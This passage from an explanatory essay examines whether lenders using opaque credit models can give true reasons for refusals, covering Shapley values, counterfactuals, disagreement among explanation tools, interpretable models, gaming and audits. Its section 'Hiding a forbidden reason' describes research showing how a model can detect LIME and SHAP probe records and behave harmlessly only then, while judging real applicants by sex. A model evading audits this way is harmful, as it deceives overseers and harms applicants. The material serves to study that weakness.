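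Defenders of notices reply that a notice can work even if few customers read it, because the firm has to write it. A card company, for example, might drop a rule about marriage counsellors rather than disclose it in a letter. When Congress extended the duty to give reasons in 1976, a Senate committee argued that lenders would be discouraged from discriminating only if they knew they had to explain their decisions.

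This is plausible, but a lender might instead keep a questionable criterion and describe it blandly, or use it to decide who sees an advertisement, since people who never apply get no notice. Disclosure also disciplines firms only if someone can compare what they do. Jin and Leslie found in a 2003 study that restaurants in Los Angeles became cleaner when they had to display hygiene grades in their windows, where passers-by could see them. A refusal letter goes to one person, who can't tell how many others were given the same reason.

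Regulators are better placed to find out. American lenders have to keep their notices for 25 months, so an examiner could count how often a lender gave a type of shop as a reason and check the reasons against its model. But when the CFPB withdrew the circulars, it announced in the same notice that it was cutting its enforcement back to what the law requires.

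## Can a firm give true reasons when its model is opaque?

A firm can meet a duty to give reasons only if it can find out why its model produced a particular result. CompuCredit could presumably do this by checking a cardholder's payments against its list of merchants. A lender that uses a large neural network may not know why it refused someone, even if it wants to tell her.

### Three kinds of opacity

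Some models are opaque because firms keep them secret. *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* (Bednarz and Przhedetsky, 2023) describes how financial firms use trade secret law to protect their scoring models, partly because patent and copyright law protect algorithms poorly. Many lenders buy their models from other companies, and secrecy can keep them from examining a model, so they may have to rely on the supplier's assurances that it is fair.

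Other models are too complicated for anyone to follow. Even if Revolut published all one billion weights of its largest model, neither its customers nor its engineers could tell from them why someone got a low score.

A firm may also not know what its training data contained or what the model learned from it. In the earlier example, staff phoned late payers in only one of the two districts. The lender could calculate exactly how much a borrower's district added to her score without knowing that the model had learned this from misleading default records.

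A disclosure law can make a firm reveal information it already has. If the firm doesn't understand its own model, the law can't make it explain the model's decisions, though it can push the firm towards a simpler model. To deal with ignorance about the training data, someone has to record where the data came from and check what it measures before training starts, whereas a duty to write to refused applicants applies only once the model is in use.

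### Reading the reasons off a score

A lender that uses an additive score can read the reasons directly from the score. Leo, an invented applicant, applies to a lender that refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%. The lender's score is in log-odds, the scale that Nadia's lender converted into a probability.

| Item | Effect on score | Running total | Default risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −3.0 | 4.7% |
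| Overdraft days | +0.8 | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| Gambling payments | +0.5 | −1.7 | 15.4% |
| Steady income | −0.2 | −1.9 | 13.0% |

The lender refuses Leo because of his overdrafts and his gambling, in that order, but the order depends on whom the lender compares him with. The baseline here is somebody with no overdrafts and no gambling payments, and the lender could choose a different one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that the official commentary on American credit law gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender can compare an applicant's points on each item with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. If people who barely passed averaged 0.5 for overdrafts and 0.1 for gambling, Leo would be 0.3 worse than them on overdrafts and 0.4 worse on gambling, so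 gambling would come first.

### Shapley values

In a more flexible model, such as XGBoost or a neural network, an item has no fixed effect. An overdraft might matter a lot for someone with high rent and hardly at all for someone else. Lenders therefore need a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model is trained.

The most popular method borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. The lender starts with a substitute value for every item, then puts in the applicant's real values one at a time and notes how much each changes the score. The size of the change can depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. With n items, and v(S) for the score when the items in S have the applicant's real values and the rest have substitutes,

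**Shapley value of item i = (1 / n!) × sum over all n! orders of [v(items before i, plus i) − v(items before i)]**

The values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the starting score. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) includes a credit refusal explained with SHAP, the standard software for this method. The starting score for "good credit" was the average, 0.7, and the applicant's score was 0.32, so the values add up to −0.38.

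Researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo have proposed a version of the Shapley method for writing refusal letters, and the bank has applied for a patent. Shanklin and colleagues give an example of how it could fail an applicant. Suppose a short credit history and a card close to its limit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, so the first two items get 2 each, and a letter with two reasons would list the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either omitted item would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either item in the letter. If the card balance in her file was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

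Ranking items by what would happen if the applicant changed each one alone doesn't always identify the true reasons. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking would leave both out.

### Two items that go together

When items are correlated, the results also depend on how the lender chooses the substitute values, which is a further problem. Suppose a model starts at −3.0 and adds 0.7 for recent overdrafts, 0.3 for returned payments and 1.0 for high rent. One in five past applicants had both overdrafts and returned payments, and the rest had neither. Half of each group had high rent. The average score is −2.3, and an applicant with all three problems scores −1.0. Three methods explain her score as follows.

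| Item | Vary each item separately | Keep linked items consistent | What the item adds to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Returned payments | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0 |
| High rent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first two columns are Shapley values. In the first, the lender draws each substitute value independently, so it sometimes scores a person with overdrafts and no returned payments, although no such person exists. In the second, it fills in a missing item with whatever the known items imply, so the two linked items split their combined contribution equally. In the third, the lender measures what each item adds once all the others are known. Overdrafts and returned payments then add nothing, because each already reveals the other.

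If the letter gives only one reason, the lender would cite overdrafts under the first method and rent under the other two. All three are sensible ways to explain the same refusal. They give the same main reason only if the lender treats overdrafts and returned payments as one item, which then scores 0.80 under every method, ahead of rent.

### How much do explanations differ in practice?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 84% said they often found that different methods gave conflicting explanations. The researchers also compared six methods themselves, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs for records similar to the applicant's. The explanations conflicted more for 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 items of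 data each, than for defendants in an American criminal justice dataset, with seven. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to people who worked with these methods, 86% of the answers about how to resolve the conflict either gave a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said the person didn't know.

Disagreement between explanations doesn't prove that any of them is false, since they may answer different questions, as in the table above. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) ran a more useful test for FinRegLab in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, using tools from seven companies, some open-source tools, and American credit bureau records. They improved the items that a tool had identified as the reasons for a refusal, and checked whether the predicted risk fell by more than when they improved random items. It reliably did with some tools, but others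 did no better than the random choice. A lender using one of those would be sending people reasons that are false in any ordinary sense.

The good tools mostly agreed once Blattner and colleagues grouped related items, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. The gap between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models. The credit bureau had hidden the names of many items, so the researchers couldn't test whether a lender could turn the right items into reasons an applicant would understand.

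Grouping doesn't remove every disagreement. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files and sorted the items into six broad groups before calculating any reasons. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. Switching between the two ways of choosing them was enough alone to change the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risks, which are known in a simulation, changed it for only about 7%.

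One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had been seriously late on payments and was using 53% of her card limit. People in the random comparison group also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had ever been late, so late payment was the main reason for her denial. Everyone in the other group had been late, but they used only 27% of their limits, so her card debt became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large. But both groups had only narrowly passed, so either seems to fit the first method in the official commentary. A lender could give her either reason and have a good argument that it was accurate.

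Regulators could require lenders to choose a method for explaining decisions and a comparison group in advance, and to keep to them. This would stop a lender from picking the most convenient reason for each customer, though the reason given still wouldn't be the only true one.

### Hiding a forbidden reason

A dishonest lender can go further and hide its use of a forbidden trait, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed. Both methods feed the model many invented records, which often combine values that no real applicant would have. A lender can train a second model to recognise these records, then judge them by a harmless rule while judging real applicants by the forbidden trait. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly cut their emissions only when they were being tested. In one demonstration, the model judged the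 German loan applicants by sex. The trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

This takes deliberate fraud, and an investigator could catch it by comparing decisions about real men and women. Less effort may be enough to make a trait look unimportant. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that grouping values such as ages into ranges, an ordinary step in preparing data, can make an item look more or less important. An analyst might do this for good reasons and never notice the effect. A low SHAP value for age is therefore weak evidence that a lender ignores age.

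### "With $300 more in savings"

A lender can tell a rejected applicant the smallest change to their record that would have led to approval, instead of dividing the score among the factors behind it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these counterfactual explanations in 2017 as a way to help people without revealing how a model works.

Suppose Leo has no savings, and each $100 of savings would take 0.1 off his score. With $300 saved, he would score −2.2, a default risk of just under 10%, and the lender would have approved him. This is a clear target he may be able to reach, and the lender can confirm it by rerunning the model. But the lender would also have approved him without the gambling payments, at 8.3%, or with half as many overdraft days, at 9.1% if the effect is proportional. The lender has to pick one of these answers or give him several.

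A true counterfactual can also hide the reason that matters most. Suppose 0.4 of Leo's baseline came from his being a man. Without it, his risk would have been 9.1% and he would have got the loan. The statement about savings would still be correct, but he would never learn that he was penalized for his sex.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) describes other ways these explanations mislead. The explanations rely on the assumptions that a change in the data corresponds to something a person can do, that it affects nothing else in the person's life, and that the model will stay the same. If Leo borrows $300 from a friend and puts it in his account, he might be approved even though he is deeper in debt. If he saves the money by skipping his car insurance, he may end up worse off even with the loan. Most people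 would also read a counterfactual as a promise, but it is only a statement about a past decision. If the lender lowers its limit to 8% while Leo is saving, it will refuse him again.

### When the inputs have no names

All of these methods start from items that people understand, such as overdrafts or savings. The final step in the simplest version of Revolut's credit model instead uses the 1,024 numbers in a customer's embedding. It adds up their contributions, so the bank could calculate exactly how much each number added to a score. The bank could then accurately tell a customer by letter that component 417 had added 0.3, but this would not give the customer a useful reason.

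The bank could look for reasons in the payments instead, by changing a customer's history and running the model again. Suppose Nadia's lender used such a model and deleted her pharmacy payment, and her predicted risk fell from 9% to 7%. The lender still wouldn't know whether the model had reacted to the pharmacy or to the money leaving her account two days before payday. Deleting the payment would also leave an impossible history, with an overdraft fee but no overdraft. A better test would replace the pharmacy with a supermarket and keep the amount and date the same. If the predicted risk still fell, the type of shop would be part of the reason.

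Someone has to think of each such test, and there are many to run. Computing Shapley values for Sudjianto and Burakov's six groups takes 64 runs of the model for each comparison. With 20 categories of spending, it would take more than a million, so the bank would have to estimate the values from a sample of those runs. With more than 900 separate events, the average in Revolut's data, exact values would be impossible to compute.

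Other approaches give only indirect evidence of why the model made a decision. Researchers can train a small model to predict something familiar from the embedding, such as the number of overdrafts. If it succeeds, the embedding contains that information, but the credit decision may not depend on it. A bank can also build a scorecard that imitates the large model and take the reasons from the scorecard. If the two agree on 95% of applicants, the bank would have no true reason for the other 5%, because the scorecard would have decided their cases differently.

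A reasonable standard would require a specific reason to describe payments the customer can recognise, and would require that changing those payments changes the result. "Three payments to betting sites in May" could meet this standard, but "spending patterns" could not. Some decisions may have no reason of this kind. If 300 ordinary payments each raised a customer's risk score by 0.003, the total of 0.9 could easily turn an approval into a refusal, yet the four largest reasons would account for only about 1% of it. Her bank could truthfully say only that many payments had each counted slightly against her. She couldn't check or contest that explanation, and it probably wouldn't satisfy a law requiring specific reasons.

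How often this happens has to be tested. Blattner and colleagues found that a few items could represent a substantial part of a model's behaviour even when it used hundreds. But those items were credit-file data that analysts had already summarised, not raw payments.

Pre-training also makes it harder to know where a reason comes from. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) says validators should ask whether an explanation reflects evidence about the lender's own borrowers or relationships the model learned before it saw them. A bank might correctly report that frequent travel counted against a customer without knowing whether that reflects evidence about its own borrowers or a pattern the model learned in pre-training on people in other countries.

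### Should lenders use only models they can explain?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks firms should use interpretable models for decisions like these instead of trying to explain opaque ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and that any other explanation would sometimes be wrong without people being able to tell when. Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate when the data consists of meaningful, well-organised items, as credit files do.

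The usual reply is that accuracy does suffer, and that this harms borrowers. Baesens and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, testing 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 had the best average AUC, 0.764, which means that it ranks a defaulter as riskier than a good borrower about 76 times in 100. CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, scored 0.750, and logistic regression scored 0.715. TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model that its developers trained on artificial tables. A lender gives it records of past borrowers and their outcomes alongside the new applicants, and it makes predictions without further training.

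Ranking five fewer pairs correctly in every hundred is a real loss from using the simpler model, but it probably overstates how much accuracy a lender must give up for interpretability. The logistic regression in this comparison fits straight lines to the data. Banks' scorecards usually divide each item into bands and give each band its own points, which captures curves and is just as easy to read. Newer interpretable methods can also capture curves and some interactions, but none of the main ones was among the 33 compared. Baesens and colleagues themselves cite several studies that found such methods often lose little accuracy. In FinRegLab's data on American borrowers, the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost was smaller, at 0.018.

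The advantage of the opaque models also varies with the data. With only 750 past borrowers, TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 and logistic regression 0.673. When the researchers removed defaulters until only one borrower in 400 defaulted, CatBoost fell to 0.683, slightly below logistic regression at 0.689, while TabPFN-3 still scored 0.718.

A better ranking doesn't guarantee a better price, either. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. A lender that loses 60% of the balance on each default would undercharge by about 0.9% of the balance if it used TabPFN-3's predictions unadjusted. Standard methods can correct this error once the lender notices it.

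Small differences in accuracy can still matter to borrowers. In FinRegLab's simulation, 27 of every 1,000 lower-income people would have missed out on a loan under a rule requiring logistic regression instead of XGBoost. Those people might well prefer the loan to a clear explanation of why they were denied. The lender should compare the opaque model with the best interpretable model it could build from the same data, since it is the one in a position to do so. It has little excuse for sending people uncertain reasons if the gap between the models is negligible. A large gap gives it a case for the opaque model, though a much weaker one if its engineers can't produce reasons that pass a test like FinRegLab's.

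It is harder to say what an interpretable alternative to Revolut's model would look like. Analysts could turn the same payments into a few dozen named items, such as wages, rent and overdrafts, and fit an additive score to them. This would lose some of the information the large model gets from the order, timing and wording of payments, but applicants would also find those patterns the hardest to understand or dispute.

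### Would applicants game the rules?

A common argument for keeping criteria secret is that applicants will game them, which can raise costs for other borrowers. Suppose 100 of a lender's 1,000 borrowers gamble, and 13% of them default, compared with 5% of the other 900. The lender announces that gambling payments count against applicants, and 60 of the gamblers start betting in cash. The group with no visible gambling now has 960 people in it, and its default rate rises from 5% to 5.5%. If the lender loses 60% of the balance on each default, it has to charge everyone in that group 0.3 percentage points more to cover the added losses, including the 900 who never gambled.

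The argument works only for criteria that people can change without becoming safer borrowers. If Leo learns that overdrafts count against him and keeps more money in his account, he will be better able to repay, which should benefit the lender. The argument also applies more to general rules published in advance than to the reasons in one person's letter, although a company that collected thousands of letters could learn much about how the model works.

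Experience with credit scores suggests firms can disclose quite a lot. FICO, the best-known American scoring company, tells people roughly how much each type of information counts: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of loans. Lenders still find its scores useful, though FICO doesn't publish the exact points and most of these factors are hard to fake.

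When people can easily change a model's inputs, a lender can design the model to account for that. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes a method that gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to change. In a field experiment in Kenya, it outperformed ordinary models when people knew the rules. Criteria based on shopping data are poorly suited to disclosure, because anyone can hide a pharmacy purchase by paying in cash. But that is also a reason not to rely on such data, since applicants may discover the criteria even if the lender doesn't disclose them.

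### Inspecting the model instead

If letters to individual customers are unreliable or help people game the model, a regulator or an independent auditor could inspect the model on everyone's behalf. An inspector can examine the firm's secrets without publishing them, and can also run the model on thousands of real records, compare results across groups, and repeat FinRegLab's test on the reasons in a lender's letters.

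The dispute over the Apple Card shows what an inspection can achieve. In November 2019 a software developer complained publicly that the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, and staff couldn't tell them why. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, though it criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The public question was whether the bank was treating women worse, and the investigation answered it far better than any letter could have. But it took 16 months, and most refused applicants will never prompt an investigation.

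What an inspection can reveal depends on the inspector's access. Bednarz and Przhedetsky warn that some trade agreements limit governments' power to demand source code. The inspector would need more than the code anyway, because a trained model's behaviour also depends on its weights and the data it receives. She also has to confirm that the model she tests is the one the lender uses, and test it on real applicants, because a firm can easily rig the answers to invented ones. If the lender chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason not to be too thorough.

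Even a thorough inspector would probably miss a mistake in one person's record, such as Nadia's misfiled gym fees, because the model would be working as designed and the payments would look normal in a sample of thousands. Nadia would spot the mistake at once, but only if someone told her that the payments had counted against her.
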